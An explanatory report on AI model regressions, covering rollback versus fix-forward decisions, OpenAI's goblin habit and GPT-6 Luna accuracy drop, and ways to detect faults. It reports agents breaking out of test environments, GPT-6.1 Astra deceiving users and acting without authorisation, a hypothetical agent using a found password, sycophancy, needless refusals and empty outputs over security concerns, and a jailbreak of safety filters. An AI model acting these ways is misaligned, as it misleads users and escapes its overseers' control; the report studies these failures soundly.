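As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any use of Article 93 to withdraw a model. It first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent developers binding requests for information. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. In September, responding to incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, a spokesman said the Commission could have models restricted,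 withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies and had not accused any company of a breach. A separate ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported. It applies to all such systems without requiring an order against a particular model.

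## Repairing with a newer version instead of reverting

In November 2025 OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins unusually often. It changed its training methods to correct this in later models rather than return users to an earlier one, but in April 2026 its new model GPT-5.5 still had the problem. Users continued to see the goblins, while keeping any improvements in the newer models.

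### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of mentioning goblins to a reward in training. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52 per cent, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time.

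With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in goblin mentions. OpenAI found that many of the users getting them had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all answers but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as answers in the other styles.

The Nerdy system prompt's instruction to use playful language explained part of the difference, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used its programming agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during training, some with the creature words and some without. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

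OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was running with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Reinforcement learning does not confine a habit to the situation in which the developer rewarded it. OpenAI also reuses some of a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so a rewarded answer that mentions a goblin can train the next version to mention goblins more often. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing the two words, and it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. The similar rise with and without the prompt fits this explanation well, but confirming it would require training a model without the reward.

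OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who liked the goblins.

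Rolling back GPT-5.5 would have achieved little because its immediate predecessor had the same habit, which OpenAI thinks may have started even before GPT-5.1. To remove this harmless figure of speech, the company would have had to go back several models and lose every improvement made since.

More harmful habits could spread in the same way, though, and would be harder to remove. OpenAI could search its data for words like "goblin", but it still had to use some judgement because most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. No list of words would reliably find answers that agree with the user for no good reason. The goblin repair was also slow. More than five months after the first measurement, OpenAI had no results to report from a model trained on the cleaned data.

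### The GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free plan, three weeks after introducing it there. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI promised more concise answers and less flattery in the release notes. The same day, OpenAI disclosed in an addendum to the model's system card that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures OpenAI used.

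The update reached people on the free plan, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and anyone using ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after using up their GPT-6 messages. Their main model, GPT-6 Sol, did not change.

OpenAI showed the six error rates in a chart without giving the numbers. It did give numbers for health questions, which Infobae (2026) reported:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version | Change |
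|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 | −12% |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 | −2.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 | −4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | −1.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | −0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 | −3.05 |

HealthBench consists of realistic health conversations and criteria that physicians wrote for scoring the answers. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the criteria include accuracy, safety, completeness and whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should.

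Some of these losses are larger in relative terms. The score on the hard questions fell by 16 per cent, and the shortfall from a perfect score on HealthBench Consensus grew by a third, from 5.0 to 6.7 points. On MentalHealthBench, the new version's standard error was about 0.97 points. If the old version's was similar and the two results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.05 points or more about once in 40 comparisons.

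The drop of 0.8 on HealthBench Professional is small enough that chance or a detail of the test set-up could explain it. OpenAI (2026) corrected its HealthBench figures for another model, GPT-6 Astra, that September because it had misconfigured the evaluations. But chance or a set-up error is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since every health score fell and all six error measures got worse.

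Brevity does not obviously explain the errors either, because a shorter answer makes fewer claims and so has fewer chances to be wrong. If each answer contains 20 claims, and each claim has a 1 per cent chance of being false, about 18 per cent of answers contain at least one error. Cutting the number of claims by 12 per cent lowers this to about 16 per cent. If any of OpenAI's six measures counts answers with at least one error, the individual claims must have become less reliable, or the model must have cut mostly true ones. Brevity may explain more of the fall in the health scores, because a short answer can leave out something the physicians' criteria require. However, the main HealthBench score also fell, even though it is adjusted for length.

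The updated model still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, which ChatGPT's free users had in August and September. Luna was itself a large improvement on GPT-5.5 Instant, with 62 per cent fewer answers containing an error in OpenAI's internal test on finance, medicine and law, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPT、無料版を「GPT-5.6 Luna」に刷新、チャット無制限に 有料版のSolも精度向上* (2026). People who had not used ChatGPT since July would probably have found it more accurate, but a daily user would have had a less accurate model on 30 October than on 28 October. The second comparison matters for deciding whether to revert, because OpenAI could have kept the 7 October version.

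OpenAI had good reasons to reduce flattery. According to Tom's Guide, a Stanford study published in *Science* in March tested 11 models on personal dilemmas and found that they sided with the user 49 per cent more often than people did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. OpenAI also faced legal pressure when Arizona's attorney general sued it on 14 October, accusing it of concealing features that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable in order to keep people using it.

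The public knows roughly how much accuracy fell with the update, but OpenAI did not publish how much flattery the update removed. Infobae cites the technology site Mixed, which pointed out that the release note had no sample conversations or comparative results.

РБК-Україна's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2* reports that OpenAI began giving paying users GPT-6.2 on 23 November, while Free and Go users remained on GPT-6 Luna with no announced date for getting the newer model. Coverage of the launch mentions neither a reversal of the October update nor a repaired version of Luna.

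### When a known regression is an acceptable trade

Almost every update makes a model worse at something, so a developer that refused every regression would hardly release anything. GPT-6.2 also had known regressions. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* mentions slightly more needless refusals on difficult test prompts and a small decline in handling extremist material that combined text and images.

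That trade is easier to defend than Luna's because OpenAI also measured the gains. In its own tests, GPT-6.2 met every requirement of especially complex instructions 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for GPT-6, and its score for understanding images rose from 47.4 to 71.7 per cent. In difficult conversations with teenagers, it followed OpenAI's safety rules 91 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 per cent previously. Subscribers who disliked the new model could also select GPT-5.6 Sol until 23 December, while people on the free plan had no similar option to keep the 7 October version of Luna.

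OpenAI treats some regressions as reasons not to release a model. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due within days or weeks. am730's *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布* quotes Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety systems, as saying that the model had become worse in two respects. It was more inclined to deceive and did not always report truthfully to users, and it carried out tasks they had not authorised, sometimes with external tools and services.

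These decisions suggest that OpenAI is stricter about a model that deceives its users or exceeds its permissions than about one that makes somewhat more mistakes. This is partly reasonable, because an agent that acts without permission can do damage before anybody notices, while a person can check a doubtful answer. But few people check every answer, and someone who acts on wrong medical advice may not be able to undo the consequences. Luna also served the free plan, so it presumably reached far more people than a flagship model such as Astra would have. If the share of factual answers with an error rises by a tenth of a percentage point, every billion answers will include another million faulty ones.

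A developer can measure a loss in advance and still misjudge it. Anthropic misjudged the loss from Claude Code's lower default effort, which could be small on average but serious for people with hard problems. Similarly, Luna's score dropped twice as much on HealthBench Hard as on the main test.

A developer should also ask whether it could get the benefit in another way. Tom's Guide notes that users can ask ChatGPT for a less enthusiastic tone in their custom instructions. People who enjoy flattery are unlikely to do so, but users can at least ask for a different tone, whereas no instruction will reliably restore lost accuracy. OpenAI did not explain why it could not change the tone without losing accuracy, or say whether it had tried to get the shorter style through the system prompt. The case for releasing this version of Luna is weak on the published figures, though OpenAI could justify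 the release by showing a large reduction in flattery.

### A simple model of the choice

A developer that decides to repair a regression can compare the drawbacks of reverting with those of releasing a newer version that fixes it. The following model of this choice is this report's own simplification, and all its numbers are invented.

Let *h* be the harm that the faulty update does per hour and *b* the benefit per hour that users lose if the developer takes the update back. The developer needs *Tr* hours to revert, *Tf* hours to repair the live version, and *Tn* hours to release a repaired update if it has reverted first. It counts all of these from the moment of the decision. The repair of the live version fails with probability *q*, in which case the fault lasts another *T2* hours. The expected costs are:

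- Reverting: *h* × *Tr* + *b* × (*Tn* − *Tr*)
- Fixing forward: *h* × *Tf* + *q* × *h* × *T2*

If the developer reverts, users experience the fault for *Tr* hours and then lose the update's benefits until the repaired version arrives. Fixing forward keeps those benefits but exposes users to the fault for longer.

Suppose that the rest of the update does one unit of good per hour (*b* = 1), reverting takes a day (*Tr* = 24 hours) and repairing the live version takes five days (*Tf* = 120 hours). The repair has a 25 per cent chance of failing (*q* = 0.25), which would add another five days (*T2* = 120 hours). If the developer reverts, the repaired update arrives after 30 days (*Tn* = 720 hours). When the fault does ten units of harm per hour (*h* = 10), the total loss is 936 units from reverting and 1,500 from fixing forward. At *h* = 5, the losses are 816 and 750, so fixing forward is slightly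 better. The losses are equal when *h* is *b* × (*Tn* − *Tr*) / (*Tf* + *q* × *T2* − *Tr*), or about 5.5.

It may seem odd that a developer should leave in place a fault that outweighs the update's benefits five to one. The reason is that the fault would last about six days on average, while reverting would deprive users of the benefits for 29. The break-even point changes considerably with the assumptions, each of which is varied here on its own:

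| Assumption | Reverting is better if *h* is above |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5.5 |
| Reverting takes 1 hour instead of 24 | 4.8 |
| The repair is certain to work | 7.3 |
| Repairing the live version takes 10 days instead of 5 | 2.8 |
| After reverting, the repaired update takes 10 days instead of 30 | 1.7 |
| After reverting, the repaired update takes 5 days instead of 30 | 0.8 |

Cutting the rollback time from a day to an hour lowers the break-even point only from 5.5 to 4.8, because most of the loss from reverting comes from the long wait for a repaired update. That wait depends partly on the developer's priorities. The repair is no longer urgent after a rollback, so the developer may test more thoroughly, move engineers to other work or save the repair for its next scheduled release. If it instead works as fast as it would have with the fault still live, it can deliver the repaired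 update in about the same five days. Reverting is then better even if the fault does slightly less harm than the update does good.

An optimistic repair estimate can also make fixing forward look better than it is. At *h* = 5 its advantage is 66, which disappears if the repair takes just over 13 hours longer than planned. Engineers often underestimate how long a repair will take, especially before they have found the cause. A developer that delays the rollback because the repair is "nearly ready", then delays it again a few days later, can end up much worse off than if it had reverted at once.

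*Tr* is zero when a developer holds back an update before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Users are not harmed and only wait longer for the benefits.

The model assumes that the old version doesn't have the fault. In the goblin case it did, so reverting would have taken away the newer version's benefits without removing the habit. More generally, *h* should include only the harm that reverting would remove. After OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, the restored version was still sycophantic, so that rollback removed only some of the harm.

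The model also leaves out a good deal:

- It adds up harm and benefit as if they fell on the same people. A fault that endangers a few vulnerable users may look small next to a slight convenience for millions, and many people would object to trading one against the other.
- It treats all harm as proportional to time. A model that leaks private data does most of its damage at once, while one that encourages a delusion may do more in the third week than in the first.
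- It assumes that the developer knows *h*, when at the start it often has only a few alarming screenshots. If the harm could be very large, it makes sense to revert first and measure afterwards.
- It gives the repaired update that follows a rollback no chance of failing, and it puts no price on the disruption of changing a model's behaviour twice.
- It omits mitigations. If a new line in the system prompt immediately halves the harm, fixing forward becomes the cheaper option for faults up to about twice as severe.

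### Rolling back at every loss

Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) tested a much stricter policy on small models. Their paper, *Pioneer Agent*, describes an automated system from Fastino Labs that finds a model's mistakes, builds new training data to correct them and retrains the model. If a new version scores lower than the previous one, the system immediately returns to the earlier data and settings instead of trying to compensate for the loss. They justify this policy by arguing that repeated fine-tuning stalls mainly because of successive fixes that each introduce a new kind of failure.

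In one test, the agent raised a model's accuracy at sorting requests by intent from 84.9 to 99.3 per cent. Adding 17 more training examples then lowered it to 98.5 per cent, and the agent rolled back. In another test, on science questions, the agent made 11 attempts. The sixth scored 72.6 per cent, and the agent discarded the last five because they all scored lower.

When the agent works on a model already in use, it also keeps a set of questions the model previously answered correctly. It accepts a new version only if that version gets at most two wrong. Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed number over a percentage because a percentage would permit more regressions as the set grew, and they think even one systematic regression deserves investigation.

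In seven scenarios using synthetic records with a growing share of errors, simple retraining on all the available data lowered performance by up to 43 points, while the agent improved or maintained it every time. This does not show how much the rollbacks contributed, because the agent also filtered out bad data and chose its examples more carefully. The records were also artificial, and the agent rejected most of its failures before they could have reached users.

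Rolling back is attractive here because training one of these models takes only 2 to 30 minutes. *Tn* in the cost model is therefore measured in hours, and the developer loses almost nothing by discarding an attempt. A company that spends weeks preparing an update to a large model would lose much more, so it is more likely to look for a repair that saves the work.

The limit of two regressions would not suit a chat model either, because its answers to the same question vary. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 questions that it got right last time, it would get about ten wrong even if it had not changed, and the rule would reject it. A developer would need a limit that allows for chance.

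One part of the agent's design would be useful for larger models. The agent always trains from the original base model, never from its last fine-tuned version, and records which data produced each result, so it can undo a change just by going back to the earlier dataset. The goblin habit spread through OpenAI's models because answers from one model became training data for another, so removing the Nerdy personality did not remove the habit. The agent's design reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, since 10 to 20 per cent of the data for a new version can come from the previous one.

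### Which policy suits which fault

The best argument for reverting is that a developer can do it before understanding the fault, since finding the cause often takes the longest. Anthropic rolled back the sampling code for Claude Haiku 3.5 while the compiler bug behind the errors was still unfixed. A developer that fixes forward has to find the cause first, and if it gets the cause wrong, users have waited for nothing. The old version has also been in use for months, whereas engineers write an urgent repair under pressure and may test it less than the update that went wrong.

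Fixing forward is better than rolling back when the earlier version has the same fault or a worse one, when the update closed a security hole that a rollback would reopen, or when the cause is known and the repair is small, as with the idle-session bug in Claude Code. Sometimes there is almost no earlier version to restore, as with the image-encoding bug in the newly released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

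Developers can influence whether reverting remains an option. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT's chat users new versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it left the July versions running in Work and Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). This kept an earlier version available for a rollback, although OpenAI might have had to adjust that version first, because it had tuned the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for chat.

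A developer can often do both, reverting first to protect users and then working on the repair while the fault no longer affects them. Anthropic did this when it rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 and later switched to exact top-k. Users get most of the advantages of both policies, provided that the developer doesn't put off the repair once the complaints have stopped.

Another weakness of fixing forward is that outsiders can't tell it from doing nothing until the repair appears. Free users of GPT-6 Luna don't know whether OpenAI is working to recover the lost accuracy or considers the matter closed. A developer could remove this doubt by publicly naming the fault and setting a date on which it will revert if the repair isn't ready. Setting a date would also guard against the developer's optimism, because it would have to decide how long users should put up with the fault before spending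 weeks on the repair.

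## How the faults were detected, and why some were missed for weeks

The faults in the cases so far went unnoticed for anywhere from a few hours to about four months. The table lists the cases from the fastest recognition to the slowest, with the undated ones last. Developers often published the date of a fix but not the date they recognised the fault. For those cases, the table gives the time until the fix, marked "at most".

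| Case | Layer changed | First signal | Who noticed | Release to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Weights | Behaviour tests | OpenAI | Before release |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | Weights | Accuracy tests | OpenAI | No later than release |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that assembles the prompt | Hateful public replies | Users and xAI | Under 13 hours |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Off-topic public replies | Users | About a day |
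| GPT-5 launch, August 2025 | Router | Complaints of poor answers | Users | About a day |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Safety filters | A jailbreak | Amazon researchers | About 2 days, but Anthropic disputed its severity |
| Claude, corrupted output, 2025 | Serving stack | Complaints | Users | At most 2.4 days (Opus 4.1) or 8 days (Sonnet 4) |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Testers' doubts, then complaints | Staff, then users | About 3 days |
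| Claude Code, length limit, 2026 | System prompt | Removal tests | Anthropic | At most 4 days |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | Weights | More content flags | OpenAI's automated tools | Under a week |
| Claude, token selection, 2025 | Serving stack | Complaints | Users | At most 10 days (Haiku 3.5) |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | Harness | Complaints | Users | At most 15 days |
| GPT-5.2, thinking time, 2026 | Harness | Not published | Not published | At most 25 days |
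| Claude, misrouted requests, 2025 | Serving stack | Complaints | Users | At most 30 days |
| Claude Code, lower effort, 2026 | Harness | Complaints | Users | At most 34 days |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | Weights | Complaints about tone, then word counts | Users, then OpenAI | About 4 months |
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Screenshots of the prompt | Users | Not published |
| Gemma, 2025 | Weights | An invented accusation | A US senator | Not published |
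| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Weights | A missed test | The developers | Not published |

Users were the first, or among the first, to notice the fault in 11 of the 19 cases. The developer's tests or monitoring detected it first in four.

Faults that many people could see at once were detected fastest. Grok posted its replies on a social network, where thousands of users could read each one. A programmer usually sees Claude Code's mistakes alone, and a colleague who tries the same task may get a good answer. Anthropic took long to recognise the lower default effort as a fault because it knew about the loss in quality in advance but not how much users would mind.

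The table includes only faults that somebody found and made public. Later updates presumably removed some faults before anyone noticed them, so the average detection time for all faults is probably longer than in these cases.

### Faults that affect few requests

A small fault can disappear in an average. Suppose a developer compares how often users give a thumbs-down to the old and new versions of a model. The number of answers it needs from each version is approximately

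*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of the old and new versions' answers that get a thumbs-down. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

This example assumes that users give a thumbs-down to 1 per cent of normal answers and 5 per cent of faulty ones. These rates are invented, but the first two shares of faulty requests below come from Claude's routing fault, the first from its start and the second from its worst hour.

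| Share of requests that are faulty | Overall thumbs-down rate | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.032% | About 1.5 million |
| 16% | 1.64% | About 5,000 |
| 100% | 5% | About 280 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so when the share of faulty requests halves, the developer needs about four times as many answers.

A popular service can collect 1.5 million answers in a short time, but ratings also change for reasons other than chance. A new school term may bring different users and raise the thumbs-down rate from 1 to 1.05 per cent, a larger increase than the 0.032 points the fault adds. The developer has to run an A/B test to separate the two effects, because comparing one week with the next can't do so, however many answers it collects.

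The developer can also look for the fault in a smaller group of requests. Anthropic could have compared ratings for short requests on the long-context servers, all of which were misrouted, with ratings for short requests elsewhere. At the illustrative rates, 280 answers from each group would have been enough to detect the fault. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, about 35,000 requests would provide 280 misrouted answers.

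Anthropic had no reason to suspect those servers in early August, so it would have needed to make such comparisons automatically for every type of server, model and software version. A hundred comparisons at the 5 per cent level would produce about five false alarms even if nothing was wrong. Requiring stronger evidence in each comparison can keep the risk of any false alarm among the hundred to 5 per cent, but it raises the number of answers needed per group from 280 to about 670, which is still very few.

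In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It knew complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes.

### Metrics that reward the fault

More data reduces the error due to chance, but it does not help if the developer is measuring something that the fault improves, such as users' approval. Suppose that flattery lowers the thumbs-down rate from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. With 35,000 answers from each version, the developer has an 80 per cent chance of finding that the flattering model is significantly better. With a million from each, the difference is about 15 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so the developer is practically certain to reach the same conclusion.

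OpenAI's A/B test of its April 2025 GPT-4o update had this weakness. Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' impressions. OpenAI similarly wrote that it needed to be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing.

A few dozen well-chosen prompts that measure the fault itself can be more informative than a million ratings. For example, if the old version approves 10 per cent of bad business plans and the new one approves 30 per cent, then by the same formula about 60 plans are enough to detect the difference.

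Somebody has to think of a fault before anyone can write prompts to test for it, which is a good reason to take testers' vague doubts seriously. A tester who finds a model slightly "off" gives the developer an idea of what to measure next, even without showing that the model is worse.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a regression caught before release

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its tests showed that the model was more inclined than its predecessor to deceive users and act without permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to introduce the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October.

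According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls laziness. These gains may have had the same source as the faults. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a report that draws on a locked database. A lazy agent gives up at the lock, an overreaching one finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it, and a good one asks for access. If OpenAI had counted only completed tasks, the overreaching agent would have scored best.

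Saachi Jain of OpenAI described this as a trade-off, saying the company needed to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

Deception about actions is also easier to test for than flattery. Software can log every file an agent opens and every command it runs, so a tester can compare the log with what the agent told the user. Deciding whether praise for a business plan is excessive takes judgement.

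The cancellation is the best public evidence that OpenAI has kept its May 2025 promise to block launches over behaviour even when other results are good, but it isn't conclusive. The press coverage gives no rates for either fault, so outsiders can't judge how much worse the model was. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny because its agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems that year, and it might have been less strict otherwise.

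According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, Jain said OpenAI would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI will have to keep measuring laziness during this training, because a model rewarded for asking permission may start to ask at every step.

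### Several faults at once

In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic had to untangle three faults that together looked like one general, erratic decline.

When several faults are present, failing to reproduce a complaint is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose three faults cause equal numbers of complaints, and an engineer has guessed the conditions that trigger one of them. She tests a sample of complaints under those conditions and fails to reproduce two thirds of them. She may conclude that most users are mistaken, although every complaint in the sample is justified.

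If engineers group complaints by model, platform, software version and session age, each fault may show up as a cluster. In Claude Code, complaints about forgetfulness would have come mainly from sessions that had been idle for an hour, and complaints about shallow answers mainly from people on medium effort.

A developer can also release changes so that their effects can be measured separately. The simplest way is to release them a week apart, but a company that makes many changes a week would fall behind. Another way is to give each change to a random half of users, with a separate random draw for each change. About half of the users with the first change then also have the second, and so do about half of those without the first. When the developer compares everyone who has the first change with everyone who lacks it, the second change affects both groups equally, so it doesn't distort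 the result. Every user contributes to every comparison, so testing three changes takes hardly more users than testing one.

Averaging over users works less well if the changes interact. One of Anthropic's display experiments suppressed the idle-session bug, so the bug would have looked milder in an average over users with and without the experiment. The developer then has to compare each combination of changes separately, with fewer users in each group.

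### Research on regressions between versions

Researchers have known for years that a hosted model can become worse at a task between versions. The best-known early study is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023). According to a summary by Chishti and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. Correct code also fails this test if the model surrounds it with explanations or formatting marks, so the drop does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. It is still a regression for a company whose software runs the model's answers automatically.

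More recently, Sheng and Lu (2026) asked in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* whether a developer can predict which answers will get worse. They examined five updates within the same model family and, as a special case, the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. On six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, they looked for "negative flips", questions that the old version answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

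In the five main updates, the new versions scored 4 to 20 points higher on average. But on HumanEval, a small programming benchmark, each new version failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved.

Sheng and Lu tested whether various signals could identify these questions. Some signals used only one version of the model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, such as how much the update changed the probability of a given answer. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between versions helped more often with hard mathematics and code. No signal was best in every case, and combining several rarely worked better than the best single signal.

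Even the good results depended on knowing which questions the old version had answered correctly, which developers usually don't know in ordinary use. Among those questions on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the new model's confidence ranked a negative flip as riskier than an unaffected question 82 to 85 per cent of the time. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

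The study also tested a kind of rollback for individual questions, sending the riskiest 10 per cent to the old model. In the most successful example, an update to Google's Gemma, this repaired 29 per cent of the negative flips on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems out of 164. Two other examples showed no clear net gain, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

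All the models in the main comparison had 7 to 9 billion weights and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so larger reasoning models may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a developer has to test each kind of task separately, not just the questions that look risky.

*Test Before You Deploy*, by Chishti and colleagues, gives examples of what such tests can find, drawn from trials with seven Claude models. When a task required JSON, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in data that nobody had requested, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. For a prompt with missing data, the old Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. Each case could break software that expected the old format, even if a person would have considered the new answer reasonable or safer.

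The trials ran each prompt at most five times, too few to measure how often this happens. A prompt that fails one time in five will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time, so the tests could easily have missed faults that occur at that rate.

### Checking a model through its API

API customers can also test whether a model has changed without knowing what the developer did. Model Equality Testing, a method from 2024, collects answers to the same prompts at two times. If the answers differ more between the two times than within each one, the model or the software around it has probably changed. The test needs many long answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that running it every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $146 per model.

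Their own method costs 14 cents. It sends the letter "x" and asks for one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them). These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages several measurements from each of the two periods being compared. It then shuffles the measurements between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the one observed.

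Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models and tested how well detection methods could distinguish them from the originals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their own method scored 0.915 and the older Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. They also designed the benchmark, and each test used only ten samples per prompt, which may have put the older method at a disadvantage.

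The researchers also monitored 189 real API endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes among the 147 endpoints run by six of the ten providers. These may not all be regressions, because the test can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless or useful ones.

Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method for detecting model changes from the output text alone. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. At a low temperature, even a tiny change to the model can switch which token it outputs, so a customer can check for changes cheaply by monitoring a few such prompts.

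Other tests check whether a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask a model about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where its wrong answers help identify it as much as its right ones do. They found that 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms did not match the advertised model. In simulations where the provider substituted another model for only 15 per cent of requests, the method detected the substitution 95 per cent of the time.

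These methods would have missed many of the faults in the table. An API test could not have detected the Claude Code changes, since the API was working correctly. An error in the sampling code may leave the log probabilities unchanged, because the code picks a token after the model has calculated them. In early August 2025, a customer who sent Sonnet 4 one request an hour would have reached a misconfigured server about once in five days. API tests are better suited to a lasting change that affects every request, such as new weights served under an old model name.

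### How far to trust complaints

Users found most of the faults in the table that reached them, but Willison pointed out that many complaints of declining quality turn out to be unfounded.

Users can honestly but wrongly believe that a model has become worse because they happened to get several bad answers. If 5 per cent of a model's answers are bad and a million people each ask three questions in a day, about 125 of them will get three bad answers. Some will complain online, where others who also got bad answers will agree. People also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, and then notice more failures.

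A surge of complaints is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of a fault. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates contain a serious fault, and that a surge follows 9 of these and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only 9 of the 36 surges, or a quarter, would then follow a faulty update. A developer that reverted after every surge would mostly undo sound updates, but one that ignored every surge would miss nine of the ten serious faults unless its own tests caught them.

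Complaints also reveal some kinds of fault more readily than others. Users notice a Thai greeting in an English answer immediately, but few will notice that a model gives slightly more wrong answers about health. OpenAI found that decline in GPT-6 Luna through its own evaluations. Flattery falls in between, because the person who receives it may enjoy it. In April 2025, screenshots let other people judge answers that the recipient might have rated highly. This is probably why complaints exposed a fault that ratings had hidden.

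Developers should be equally careful with their own evidence. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's evaluations initially found no fault when users had correctly reported one. A clean result is reassuring only if the evaluation would have detected the fault. A developer can check this by deliberately damaging a copy of the system. For example, the developer could send 5 per cent of the test requests to a badly configured server, or delete the model's earlier reasoning, and see whether the scores fall. If they don't, a clean result on that evaluation is no reason to dismiss users who report symptoms of that fault.

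The most useful complaints contain something an engineer can test. In its 2026 postmortem, Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the faults thanks to people who had used Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. Users of consumer apps usually can't go back to the old version to compare, but they can save a dozen prompts and answers from when the model worked well. If they rerun the prompts several times after an update and the answers are consistently worse, they have much better evidence than an impression.

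## How fast and how completely the updates were reversed

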